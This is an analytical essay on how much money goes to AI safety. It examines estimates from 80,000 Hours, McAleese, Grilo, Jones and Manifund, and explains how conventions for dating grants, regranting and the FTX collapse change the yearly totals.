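The "100 times" was probably left over from an earlier version of the profile. Rachel Sadoff wrote a critical essay, *Artificial Intelligence as an Effective Altruism Cause Area*, as a Harvard undergraduate. It quotes the 80,000 Hours profile of the time as saying that spending on developing AI was "over 100 times" the spending on safety and governance, which Sadoff gives as $9 million. A billion dollars is about 111 times $9 million, which fits that phrase. If the phrase was left over, someone updated the safety figure but not the ratio. This explanation is inferred from the numbers, and 80,000 Hours doesn't seem to have confirmed it.

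The slip makes little difference to Hilton's broader point. If safety spending was $50 million, capabilities spending had to be only $5 billion to be 100 times as large, and his middle figure is well above that. But his low estimate does not support the claim of "at least 100 times" for 2020.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, uses internal data to show how the company divides its computing power. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), safety work took about 6% of the computing used for AI research and development in one week of July. Other research and development therefore used about 16 times as much. The 6% excludes salaries and reflects Anthropic's own definition of safety work, so it can't be compared directly with Hilton's ratios.

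### From a ratio to neglectedness

AI safety has very little money compared with the industry whose products it is meant to make safe, and people usually cite these ratios to show that it is neglected. They assume that donors and researchers take the best opportunities first, so each extra dollar achieves less as a field grows. On that assumption, a field with very little money should still have some of its best opportunities open.

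The comparison with industry spending supports this argument less than it seems to. How much an extra dollar achieves depends on how much safety funding there already is and how many useful projects still need money. If the field has $50 million and a long list of good unfunded projects, a donor should want to give whether companies are spending $1 billion or $340 billion. The companies' spending matters only if it changes what safety researchers need to do, for example by giving them less time or more systems to study. It probably does both, but no one can work out from this whether the right ratio of company spending to safety spending is 5 to 1 or 500 to 1.

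The comparison is still common. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, an economic study of the risk that AI causes human extinction, Growiec and Prettner (2025) observe that safety spending is close to zero as a share of world output and tiny next to the AI industry's research spending, and they call the underinvestment "colossal". They also make a separate argument that doesn't depend on the comparison, based on how much consumption people should be willing to give up to avoid extinction.

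Sadoff objected that spending in a parallel field is a poor benchmark for neglectedness. The cost of making good policy varies enormously, so $9 million isn't necessarily too little just because companies spend 100 times as much. Sadoff also complained that 80,000 Hours gave no source for its estimate of up to a 10% chance of a serious catastrophe, and concluded that "hypothetical catastrophes can only be assigned hypothetical price tags". In Sadoff's view, money for AI comes at the expense of people dying now of diseases such as tuberculosis.

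Sadoff is right about the benchmark. A good rule for inspecting aircraft doesn't become more expensive to write because airlines have bought more planes. 80,000 Hours itself makes a more defensible comparison in *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, where it sets spending on poverty against the number of people who need help. It compares the $1.7 trillion that the United States spends on welfare for about 40 million people in relative poverty, or about $42,500 a person, with less than $200 billion of overseas aid for 800 million people in extreme poverty, or less than $250 a person.

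The best reply to Sadoff is to do the same for AI and estimate how much harm the money could prevent, instead of comparing it with industry spending. That estimate requires a probability of catastrophe and some idea of how far money can reduce it. The complaint about hypothetical price tags therefore still applies, but making the estimate does show which guesses matter.

### Jones's calculation

The most prominent recent version of this reply is *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* by Charles Jones (2025), an economist at Stanford. Jones starts from the value that US agencies place on a life when they write safety rules, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Jones also points to Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease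 that killed about 0.3% of those at risk.

He then builds a model in which people divide their income between consumption and reducing the risk of extinction. They should keep moving money to risk reduction until the last dollar is worth the same either way. If *s* is the share of income that goes to reducing the risk, this gives

*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *V*

Here *δ* is the probability of extinction, *V* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption, and *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones first tries numbers that he considers low, with *η* at 0.01, *δ* at 1% and *V* at 180. He uses 180 because $10 million is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. Multiplying the three numbers gives 1.8%, so on these numbers people should spend nearly 2% of GDP on reducing the risk.

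In the full model's baseline case, extinction has a 1% chance of happening after ten years, and money can remove at most half of that risk. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The baseline gives no weight to future generations. Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year, which reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

Because he was unsure of these inputs, he also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, mostly where the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. When he raised the maximum extinction risk from 2% to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

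The baseline result is hard to reconcile with Jones's own valuation of life. In slides from an August 2025 talk, Jones states that spending a year's GDP would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.75%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 a person, but a year's GDP is $85,000 a person. The recommended policy of spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years has the same problem, because it costs about $134,000 a person and lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000.

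The likely reason is that the model counts the benefit of ten years' spending but the cost of only one. If it counted all ten years of costs, even the first dollar spent in the baseline case would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety, and the best policy would be to spend nothing.

This doesn't refute the general argument, but it makes the result depend much more on the size of the risk. AI researchers in a large survey that Jones cites gave a median probability of 5% or 10% for existential catastrophe, depending on the question. At a 5% risk, the first dollar would buy about $2 of safety even with the full cost included. At a 1% risk, it would buy slightly more than $1 of safety if people cared about one future generation in the way Jones allows for, which triples the value at stake. Large spending can therefore still make sense, but not for a selfish person who accepts a 1% risk and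 the rest of Jones's baseline.

The effect of spending on risk is even more uncertain. Sadoff reports that 80,000 Hours expected doubling the effort on AI risk to reduce the risk by about 1%, and called this negligible. But the doubling would have cost only another $9 million a year. In Jones's baseline, reducing the risk by 1% takes about 3% of a year's US GDP, or roughly $840 billion. Even if the extra $9 million a year had to continue for ten years, the 80,000 Hours estimate implies that safety spending is more than 9,000 times as effective as Jones assumes.

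80,000 Hours and Jones could both be roughly right, since 80,000 Hours was thinking about the first few million dollars in a nearly empty field and Jones about programmes on the scale of a national economy. In Jones's model, though, the first $100 million is hardly more effective per dollar than the next $100 billion, so the model leaves out the possibility that a neglected field has unusually good opportunities. A donor deciding whether to give $1 million to a research group would learn more from looking at what the group could do with the money.

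### Against a total of $100 million

Jones's paper doesn't estimate current global spending on AI safety, but some of his readers have supplied a figure. In *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude), the pseudonymous Effective Altruism Forum writer Impatient_Longtermist (2025) compared Jones's results with global AI safety spending of just over $100 million in 2024. That total probably comes from McAleese's tally of grants. The post concludes that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times as much.

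The lower multiple corresponds to 1% of US GDP, about $290 billion. The higher one corresponds to $1.5 trillion, about 5% of GDP, although the post's stated range is 1% to 8%. At 8%, the multiple would be about 23,000.

The estimate of current spending hardly needs to be accurate for this purpose. Even if the $100 million misses so much company spending that the true total was $1 billion, Jones's 1% of GDP would still be 290 times as large. An error in the assumed risk or in the assumed effectiveness of spending could easily matter more, and could reduce the recommended amount to zero.

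Jones himself tends to state the conclusion less precisely. His slides end by claiming that spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion, is "straightforward" to justify. In an interview for Stanford's business school (Gilson 2026), he said he couldn't give the exact number but that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

One commenter on the forum post objected that Jones values a life at $10 million, while charities recommended by GiveWell can save one for about $5,000. Someone trying to save as many lives as possible shouldn't pay some 2,000 times more than necessary. Impatient_Longtermist agreed, but thought Jones was writing for policymakers, who already use the $10 million figure and are mainly responsible for their own citizens. This is a fair defence of the paper, but it also means that donors can't use the paper to conclude that AI safety is a better cause than global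 health.

The economist Judith Chevalier, who published a comment on the paper, doubted that governments would ever spend on this scale. In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) estimated that about $3 billion of US spending on protection from asteroids had reduced the chance of a devastating impact over ten years by 12 in a million. For 340 million people, this works out at about $0.75 million for each life saved on average, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's approach would suggest. She thought that part of the reason might be free-riding, which is also a problem for AI safety research, because a country that deflects an asteroid also protects countries that paid nothing.

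Her figures are also a better benchmark than spending on AI capabilities, because they cover spending to prevent a similar kind of disaster. The United States spent about $300 million on asteroid defence in 2025, against a yearly risk that Chevalier put at 2.4 in a million. A 1% risk from AI over ten years is about 400 times as large per year. Spending the same amount per unit of risk would mean about $125 billion a year for AI.

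That number shouldn't be taken as a budget, since engineers have a good idea of how to deflect an asteroid and nobody has a comparably clear plan for AI. But someone who accepts a risk anywhere near 1% would struggle to explain why AI safety received less than asteroid defence.

It is also unclear what governments would buy with so much money. In his slides *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, questioned whether spending on safety can be separated from decisions about how fast to develop AI. Most proposals for reducing the risk also affect development. If a company delays a powerful model for six months to test it, the main cost is the revenue it gives up, which none of the estimates of safety spending would include.

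## McAleese's year-by-year tally of grants, including 2021 and 2022

Stephen McAleese's *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* (2023) is a guide for people seeking funding for AI safety work. To show them who funded the field, he added up grants from 2014 onwards, and in January 2025 he extended the tally to the end of 2024. The tally's last figure is close to the total of just over $100 million that Impatient_Longtermist compared with Jones's results.

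### How the tally works

McAleese added up AI safety grants by year from the records of the main AI safety funders, which were Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and the FTX Future Fund. He put a few large gifts from elsewhere in an "other" category. He counted each grant in full in the year it was awarded, so the tally overstates spending in the first year of a five-year grant and understates it in the next four.

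McAleese also had to avoid counting regranted money twice. About half of the Long-Term Future Fund's money came from Open Philanthropy, including $3.1 million in 2023, so he removed Open Philanthropy's grants to the fund and kept the fund's own grants to researchers. He doesn't mention removing the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants to the Long-Term Future Fund, but any error must be small because the Long-Term Future Fund gave only $4 million to $5 million a year to AI safety.

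The tally is partly estimated. The Long-Term Future Fund also pays for work on pandemics and other risks, so McAleese estimated AI safety's share of its grants, at about half in 2022 and two-thirds in 2023. For Open Philanthropy, he seems to have used the funder's own categories. Its records for 2022 list 47 grants under AI risk, totaling $72.3 million, and McAleese's figure for that year was about $73 million. Counting this way leaves out some relevant grants. For example, Open Philanthropy listed a $2 million grant in June 2022 for BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety, under community building.

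McAleese called his totals conservative because they leave out most smaller donors, as well as companies and universities, whose spending he estimated separately.

### The yearly totals

McAleese shows his totals as bars on a chart. The figures below are instead reconstructed from amounts in the text of his overview and from awards described earlier, so all are approximate and several are only limits.

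| Year | Total | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | At least $34 million | Open Philanthropy's awards to OpenAI and MIRI |
| 2018 | Probably under $30 million | What Todd's three-year average leaves over |
| 2019 | At least $55 million | Open Philanthropy's award for CSET |
| 2020 and 2021 together | About $150 million, at least $52 million of it in 2021 | Open Philanthropy's cumulative total, cryptocurrency gifts and the Survival and Flourishing Fund |
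| 2022 | About $117 million | Open Philanthropy $73 million, FTX Future Fund $32 million, Survival and Flourishing Fund $7 million, Long-Term Future Fund $5 million |

The limit for 2018 comes from Todd's figure of $40 million a year, or $120 million for 2017 to 2019. The awards to OpenAI, MIRI and CSET account for $89 million of that total, leaving about $30 million for all other grants combined in those years.

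The figure for 2020 and 2021 takes more steps to calculate. According to McAleese, Open Philanthropy had awarded about $336 million to AI safety by the end of 2023, including $73 million in 2022 and $46 million in 2023, which leaves about $217 million awarded by the end of 2021. If up to $120 million of that came in 2017 to 2019, and less than $10 million before 2017, then at least $90 million came in 2020 and 2021. The cryptocurrency gifts that McAleese counted add about $41 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund adds up to $16 million.

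The total for 2022 is the most reliable, but even that total depended on a few large awards. Open Philanthropy's three biggest AI grants were $14.5 million for alignment research on deep learning, $13.3 million for research at MIT on trends in AI, and $10.7 million for Redwood Research. Together they made up more than half of what it awarded to AI safety that year.

To smooth out such jumps, McAleese also calculated a moving average. A reader pointed out that his first formula gave the latest year only a third of the weight, and he raised it to 40%. His best-known summary of the trend, an average rise of about $13 million a year, appears in both the 2023 version and the 2025 update, but it looks out of date. Even if the total had been zero in 2014, a rise of only about $11 million a year would have brought it to his 2024 figure of $111.2 million. He may have fitted a line to the bars, or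 not recalculated the average when he added the later years.

### The cryptocurrency gifts of 2021

In 2021, when rising cryptocurrency prices also increased Tallinn's giving, an anonymous donor gave MIRI $15.6 million in cryptocurrency. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave MIRI another $4 million and gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency with a face value of about $665 million. McAleese's "other" category includes the anonymous gift and $25 million for the Future of Life Institute, but not the $665 million.

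Without the gift, the tally through the end of 2022 comes to roughly $400 million. Including it would have made 2021 much larger than all the other years combined, and AI safety funding would have appeared to fall by more than 80% in 2022, even though the main funders gave a great deal that year.

Leaving out the gift makes sense if the aim is to estimate how much money reached AI safety work each year. Nobody can sell that much of a small cryptocurrency at the listed price, and the institute didn't need to spend the proceeds quickly. One of McAleese's readers guessed that it might raise $300 million from the sale and spend $30 million a year for ten years. Another expected it to spend far less in 2024, and seems to have been right. McAleese put the institute's grants that year at about $5 million, although he was unsure of the figure. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of funders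 from the fundraising platform Manifund, lists eight grants from the institute in 2025, totalling $7.1 million, or about 1% of the gift's face value. The institute also spends money on its own campaigns, so its grants understate its total spending.

McAleese describes the $25 million as a donation to the institute, but he may have been counting a $25 million grant programme that the institute announced in 2021 and paid for from Buterin's gift. If so, the tally already includes a small part of the $665 million, and adding the whole gift would count $25 million twice.

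McAleese also treats the two organisations slightly inconsistently. MIRI spent about $2.1 million in 2017, so most of a $15.6 million gift was bound to sit in its reserves for years, as Buterin's gift did at the Future of Life Institute. A consistent rule would count both gifts or neither. Without the two cryptocurrency amounts in the "other" category, the total for 2020 and 2021 would fall from about $150 million to about $110 million.

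### The FTX Future Fund in 2022

The FTX Future Fund began making grants in February 2022. McAleese estimated that it had given about $20 million to AI safety by June and $32 million by August. Its largest AI grants included $5 million for the research nonprofit Ought to build Elicit, an AI research assistant, and $1.5 million for alignment theory research by Lionel Levine at Cornell. It also gave AI Impacts $250,000 for a survey of AI researchers.

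FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. McAleese stopped counting at 1 August because many recipients of grants made after 11 August had to return the money. He warned that even $32 million could be too high, since the fund may never have paid some of the grants it had announced.

The August cut-off follows a rule in US bankruptcy law that lets a bankrupt company's estate reclaim some payments from the last 90 days before the filing. The estate can go back two years if it can show that a payment was a fraudulent transfer, so recipients could lose grants from before August too. For example, Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, later settled with the FTX estate for about $27 million, equal to everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. Most of that money was unrelated to AI safety research.

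McAleese doesn't estimate how much of the $32 million AI safety groups were able to keep. The total for 2022 is $117 million if they kept all of it, $101 million if they kept half, and $85 million if they kept none. A researcher whose grant was reclaimed in 2023 may already have done the work, so the higher figures could still be right as a measure of activity in 2022, but they are a poor guide to what donors ended up paying.

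The collapse did more damage to expected funding for later years. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*, a 2023 overview, put the loss across all the causes the fund supported at several hundred million dollars a year, compared with expectations a year earlier. By September 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund was reporting a shortfall of $450,000 a month.

### What the tally shows for 2023 and 2024

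Adding the next two years makes it easier to see how unusual 2022 was. The table uses McAleese's figures, in millions of dollars.

| Funder | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 73 | 46 | 63.6 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 7 | 30 | 13.2 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 5 | 4.3 | 4 |
| These three together | 85 | 80 | 81 |

On these figures, the three funders still operating after 2022 gave almost the same amount in each of the three years. The total for 2024 reached $111.2 million only because McAleese added about $30 million from other sources. The largest of these sources were the US National Science Foundation, with $10 million, and a grant programme at OpenAI, with $9.9 million. Some of this money may be counted twice, since Open Philanthropy paid for a quarter of the science foundation's $20 million programme.

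But the flat trend probably isn't real. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts the funder's 2024 commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding at $168 million, more than two and a half times McAleese's figure for the same year. Using that figure in his table would raise the 2024 total from $111 million to about $216 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's chart, as reported by Manifund, shows $41 million for all its giving in 2024, about twice the total McAleese found for the fund.

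Some of the difference comes from definitions, because fieldbuilding includes grants that Open Philanthropy used to list under community building. Timing also contributes, because McAleese finished his update in January 2025, and Open Philanthropy often publishes grants months after making them and never publishes some at all. In a comment on Jacco's *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (2025), a reader suggested that the public database might be missing up to half of that year's spending on catastrophic risks, and Jacco adjusted his figures for 2024 and 2025 to allow for this.

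The total for the latest year in any tally of public grants is therefore likely to be too low. This is less of a problem for 2022 than for 2024, because more of the 2022 grants had time to appear before McAleese last updated his post. But his figure of $73 million for Open Philanthropy could still leave out grants that the organization chose not to publish.

### Grilo's forecast for 2025

A forecast from July 2022 shows how hard it was to predict the later growth. In *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, Grilo (2022) adjusted the 107 grants that Open Philanthropy then listed under AI risk for inflation and fitted a straight line to the yearly totals from 2015 to 2021. He did this during a paid work trial at Epoch, a group that studies trends in AI.

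The line rose by about $9 million a year. Extending it and assuming 1.75% annual inflation gave $105 million for 2025 and $170 million for 2030. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus made lower predictions at the time, of $70 million for 2025 and $125 million for 2030.

Grilo's results also offer a check on the reconstruction above. Working backwards from his forecast gives an average of about $31 million a year for 2015 to 2021, or $216 million in total. McAleese's figures imply $217 million. Both used the same public database, so the close match suggests that they read it in the same way, but doesn't show that the database was complete.

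The trend was weak, because it rested on seven yearly totals and the line accounted for only 42% of the variation between them. The p-value was 0.114, which means that if there had been no trend, chance alone would have produced a slope at least this steep, up or down, about 11% of the time. Based on this, Grilo wrote that he was 90% confident that annual grants had grown, but a p-value isn't the probability that there is no trend.

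After a commenter questioned his statistics, Grilo ran another test and found that grant sizes fitted a lognormal distribution much better than a normal one, with many small grants and a few very large ones. McAleese's figures for Open Philanthropy show the same pattern, with a median AI safety grant of $257,000 and an average of $1.67 million. One large grant can therefore determine a year's total, and a straight line can't predict when the next one will come.

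Grilo didn't give a range for 2025, but a standard 90% prediction interval calculated from his published statistics runs from under $10 million to about $200 million.

Grilo's trend line implies about $71 million for 2022, close to the $73 million in McAleese's tally, but about $82 million for 2023, far more than the $46 million that McAleese found. Coefficient Giving's public records for 2025 show $324 million from its main AI fund, about three times Grilo's forecast and more than four times the Metaculus prediction. Coefficient Giving puts its 2025 commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding at $351 million. Inflation was higher than Grilo assumed, but correcting for that would raise his forecast only to about $120 million.

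The result is also well outside the 90% interval, which means that the funder's behaviour changed. Even a careful reading of the grants up to 2021 would not have revealed this. McAleese's average rise of $13 million a year describes the past decade but would have been no better as a forecast.

### The totals for 2025 and 2026

The newest tally by funder is Manifund's, last updated on 1 November 2026. Its figures for 2025 add up to about $566 million. Coefficient Giving gave the most, $409 million, followed by Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors, with $60 million. The total includes $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general, so the amount for AI safety alone may be closer to $480 million.

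The funders' expected giving for 2026 totals about $1.85 billion, roughly 16 times the reconstructed total for 2022. Coefficient Giving accounts for $1 billion of this. It reports committing $352 million in August 2026 alone, about three times the tally's 2022 total.

Some of the other expected amounts are much less certain. The OpenAI Foundation's is $250 million, but in June the foundation was still finalising its first $130 million or so of grants under the programme, and by November it hadn't published a list of recipients. The programme also covers biological threats, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people, so part of the money would fall outside McAleese's definition of AI safety. Longview's $200 million figure comes from a hiring page that it has since taken down.

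Regranting is also more common than it was in 2022. Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot Impact, which now makes its own grants. The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026 and is passing most of its remaining money through another grantmaker, Lightcone Commons. Manifund acknowledges that some money appears in more than one row but doesn't think this double counting changes the overall picture.

Manifund also runs Trace, a database of more than 4,500 grants going back to 2003, which includes an archived copy of the FTX Future Fund's list. Trace could eventually replace McAleese's series for 2017 to 2022, but it isn't audited. Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the cause labels and may have got some wrong. Where funders don't report their giving, Manifund uses its own best guess.

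## First source of disagreement: when a grant counts as spending

In January 2019, Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University $55 million to launch CSET and intended the money to last five years. Someone estimating AI safety spending for 2019 could count all $55 million, average it with awards from nearby years, or count only a fifth of it. The estimators have used all three conventions, and the choice can more than double a year's total.

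### Three ways to date a grant

McAleese and Grilo counted each award in full in the year the funder made it. This method requires only the award's amount and date, which most funders publish, and it gives the best record of what funders decided. It suits people looking for grants, such as McAleese's readers, but it poorly measures the work done in a year.

Todd's three-year average smooths out Open Philanthropy's largest awards, which makes it useful for comparing causes. But it depends on which years it covers, and if that period ends soon after a large award, the average includes money that nobody will spend for years.

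Farquhar assigned money to the years in which people did the work, which comes closest to measuring spending. This method requires knowing how long each grant lasts and guessing how fast the recipient will spend it. His schedule for the Future of Life Institute's first grants looks reasonable. Open Philanthropy, which helped to fund them, says applicants' budgets had to fit within three years. An even split over three years from 2016 would put a third of the money in each year, and Farquhar's shares were all within four percentage points of that.

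### The two largest awards

Open Philanthropy awarded OpenAI $30 million in March 2017, at $10 million a year for three years. The CSET grant was for five years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. The table shows the spending counted for each grant under each convention, in millions of dollars.

| Year | Full award | Average for 2017 to 2019 | Spread over the term |
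|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 30 | 28.3 | 10 |
| 2018 | 0 | 28.3 | 10 |
| 2019 | 55 | 28.3 | 21 |
| 2020 to 2023, each year | 0 | outside the average | 11 |
| All years | 85 | 85 | 85 |

For 2019 alone, the two grants contribute $55 million, $28 million or $21 million, depending on the counting method. The $28 million average overstates spending in all three years. On an even schedule, OpenAI and CSET would have used only $41 million by the end of 2019, or about $14 million a year. The average also includes the other $44 million, which CSET was not due to spend until 2020 or later.

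Todd's estimate of $40 million for 2019 includes the $28 million average. Replacing that average with $21 million would reduce his estimate to about $33 million, before any correction for smaller multi-year grants.

Moving the three-year window also makes a large difference. Open Philanthropy gave CSET another $8 million in January 2021 and $38.9 million in August 2021. Awards to OpenAI and CSET together averaged $18 million a year from 2018 to 2020 and $34 million a year from 2019 to 2021.

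### What the OpenAI grant was for

The grant was general support, so OpenAI could spend it on anything, and Open Philanthropy noted at the time that most of OpenAI's work was on advancing AI. OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with this broader proposal. Under the agreement, Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with another board member. He planned to visit about once a week and to encourage research on alignment.

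Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership, not from the work its money would pay for. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within about 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than groups that worked only on reducing risk.

Someone counting money given for the sake of safety can therefore include the whole $30 million, but someone counting money spent on safety research should include much less. The first $10 million was about 35% of OpenAI's spending in 2017. If OpenAI divided it like the rest of its budget, and Farquhar's estimate of its safety spending was right, only about $160,000 went to safety. His estimate was probably too low, but even five times that amount would be less than a tenth of the $10 million.

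Leaving out the OpenAI grant reduces the 2019 figure by $10 million if the estimator averages or spreads the awards. It doesn't change the 2019 figure if the estimator counts grants by award date, because the whole grant then falls in 2017.

### Rebuilding the awards for 2017 to 2019

The next table lists eight of Open Philanthropy's AI awards from 2017 and 2019, including the two largest. The last column shows each award divided by its term, where the funder stated one.

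| Recipient | Awarded | Amount ($ million) | Term | Per year ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2017 | 30.0 | 3 years | 10.0 |
| Future of Humanity Institute | March 2017 | 2.0 | none stated | |
| AI policy programme at UCLA's law school | 2017 | 1.5 | none stated | |
| MIRI | October 2017 | 3.75 | 3 years | 1.25 |
| CSET | January 2019 | 55.0 | 5 years | 11.0 |
| MIRI | Early 2019 | 2.65 | 2 years | 1.33 |
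| Eight doctoral students in machine learning | May 2019 | 2.3 | 5 years | 0.47 |
| Jacob Steinhardt's group at Berkeley | December 2019 | 1.1 | 3 years | 0.37 |

These awards total about $37 million for 2017 and $61 million for 2019, and both totals are minimums. OpenAI and CSET received 86% of the money, and the other six awards total $13 million.

The 2018 awards are harder to reconstruct. By December 2019, Open Philanthropy's database listed 11 AI grants for 2018 and four for 2019, but the 2018 grants were worth less in total. Todd's estimate implies $120 million for the three years. Subtracting the $98 million in the table leaves $22 million for the 2018 awards, any awards missing from the table, and three years of giving by every other donor. The 2018 awards therefore probably totaled well under $22 million, unless Todd's unlisted adjustments removed part of a large grant.

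Without OpenAI and CSET, less than $12 million a year of Todd's $40 million remains. The other donors whose giving he guessed can't have supplied much more than $7 million of that remainder, which is a tighter limit than the $10 million estimated earlier.

Even the award date can be ambiguous. Open Philanthropy's database dates the CSET grant to January 2019, but Karnofsky (2020), in *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*, wrote that the funder had already counted it in its review of 2018. Dating the grant to 2018 would cut the 2019 awards in the table from $61 million to $6 million and make 2018 the record year. The three-year average and the spread figures would change little.

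The funder's categories cause smaller problems. When Grilo analysed the database, only three of its AI grants were labelled as AI in the downloadable file, so he had to rely on the website. Some relevant grants were in other categories. For example, Longterm Wiki, a reference site that reproduces the funder's grant descriptions, lists a $100,000 award to the Future of Life Institute from May 2017 under global catastrophic risks, although the money was mainly to help the institute run a call for technical research on risks from AI.

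### Why awards run ahead of spending

Suppose a funder makes only three-year grants, and recipients spend them evenly, starting in the year of the award. The funder awards $10 million in the first year, $15 million in the second and $22.5 million in the third. In the third year, recipients spend a third of each award, or $15.8 million in total. That year's awards are 42% higher than its spending, even though all recipients are spending on schedule.

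If the funder had awarded $10 million every year, spending would have equaled awards. If its awards had instead fallen from $22.5 million to $15 million to $10 million, spending in the third year would again have been $15.8 million, well above that year's awards. So the drop in Open Philanthropy's awards from 2022 to 2023 in McAleese's tally is probably larger than any drop in the work they paid for.

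Most of the delay comes after recipients have the money, because they need time to hire people or want to keep some of it in reserve. Slow payment doesn't seem to explain much of the gap. Karnofsky reported a median of 13 days between recommending a grant and paying it in 2019, though this may not reflect later instalments.

Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) describes an award of £1.62 million, about $2 million at the time. The institute planned to save more than 60% of this rather than spend it, putting £1 million into its reserves. This would raise them from £327,000 to £1.33 million, a little over a year's expenses, and let the institute offer people jobs without waiting to hear about other grants.

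Award dates can be misleading for a single organisation such as MIRI. Open Philanthropy aimed to cover about half of MIRI's annual budget, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*. By award date, it gave MIRI $3.75 million in 2017, nearly twice what MIRI spent that year, and no general support in 2018. If the grants are spread over their terms, Open Philanthropy covered about a third of MIRI's spending in 2018 and 43% in 2019, much closer to its aim.

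Other recipients show the same pattern on different scales:

- Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class* counts five years of support for eight doctoral students as a single 2019 award. The amount is an estimate, because the funder couldn't know future tuition fees or exchange rates.
- Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)* records $1.1 million over three years for Steinhardt to fund students. Since the award came in December, he can have spent hardly any of it in 2019.
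- The Center for Human-Compatible AI received about $11 million in 2021. It had planned to spend $2.15 million in 2020, so this was enough for about five years at that rate.

CSET remains the most striking case. Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support* describes the $8 million awarded in January 2021 as an addition to the original grant, which had three years left. The $38.9 million awarded that August was for three years. By then Open Philanthropy had awarded CSET $102 million in less than three years. The two 2021 awards could make up as much as half of the $90 million or more that Open Philanthropy awarded to AI safety in 2020 and 2021.

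*CSET Receives 42 Million Grant Set to Self Fund Through 2025*, an article in Georgetown's student newspaper, The Hoya, gives a slightly higher figure for the last award and reports that it would fund the centre through 2025. Spreading $102 million over 2019 to 2025 gives $14.6 million a year. But the three-year term would have ended in 2024 if it had started in August 2021, so even a published term leaves some doubt about when the recipient will start using the money.

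### Money that appears more than once

A tally can count the same money several times if it is regranted more than once. In 2019 the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative gave about $2 million to start the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The initiative had received the money from Tallinn, and the fund passed it on to other organisations. A tally that counted Tallinn's donation, the initiative's grant and the fund's grants would record the $2 million as $6 million. Some of the recipients, such as the Future of Life Institute, also make grants.

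An estimator who adds funders' databases together can count the same grant twice. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, has paid for many of the grants that Open Philanthropy recommended, so some awards, such as the one for Steinhardt's group, appear in both Good Ventures' *Grants Database* and Open Philanthropy's database.

Counting spending by the organisations that do the work avoids most but not all of this problem. Longterm Wiki records a $100,000 grant to AI Impacts that went through MIRI, which managed AI Impacts' finances. If MIRI's total already includes AI Impacts, adding the two organisations' budgets would count AI Impacts' spending twice.

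### What organisations spent in 2019

In December 2019, several organisations reported their spending and reserves. The table covers four that also gave figures for 2018. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and the last column includes funding that donors had promised but not yet paid.

| Organisation | Spent in 2018 | Spent in 2019 | Planned for 2020 | Cash and pledges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 3.75 | 6.00 | 6.80 | 9.35 |
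| Center for Human-Compatible AI | 1.45 | 2.00 | 2.15 | 4.65 |
| Ought | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.50 | 1.80 |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Total | 5.84 | 9.25 | 11.70 | 16.11 |

Their combined spending grew by 58% in 2019, and they still held or expected enough money for about 21 months at that year's rate. Some of the donations they had attracted therefore hadn't yet been spent. The figures for 2020 are only plans, and actual spending can differ substantially from plans. MIRI had expected to spend about $4.8 million in 2019 but spent about $6 million.

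These figures allow a rough total for 2019. AI Impacts spent another $0.3 million. CSET would add $11 million if it used its grant evenly, but it was new and still hiring, so it probably spent less in its first year. The Future of Humanity Institute gave no figure, so this total uses Farquhar's $1.8 million for 2017. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge spent about $1 million, as did the parent organisation of the Foundational Research Institute, which studies how to prevent extreme suffering. Both also worked on subjects other than AI.

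Together, these organisations spent about $25 million. This excludes companies, most university researchers and people with individual grants, so spending on the whole field was higher. After spreading the CSET grant and removing OpenAI, the corresponding figure from Todd's estimate is about $23 million. The close match is partly luck, since Todd counted donations from one movement and some of these organisations had other funders. Both figures are far below the $61 million or more that Open Philanthropy alone awarded that year.

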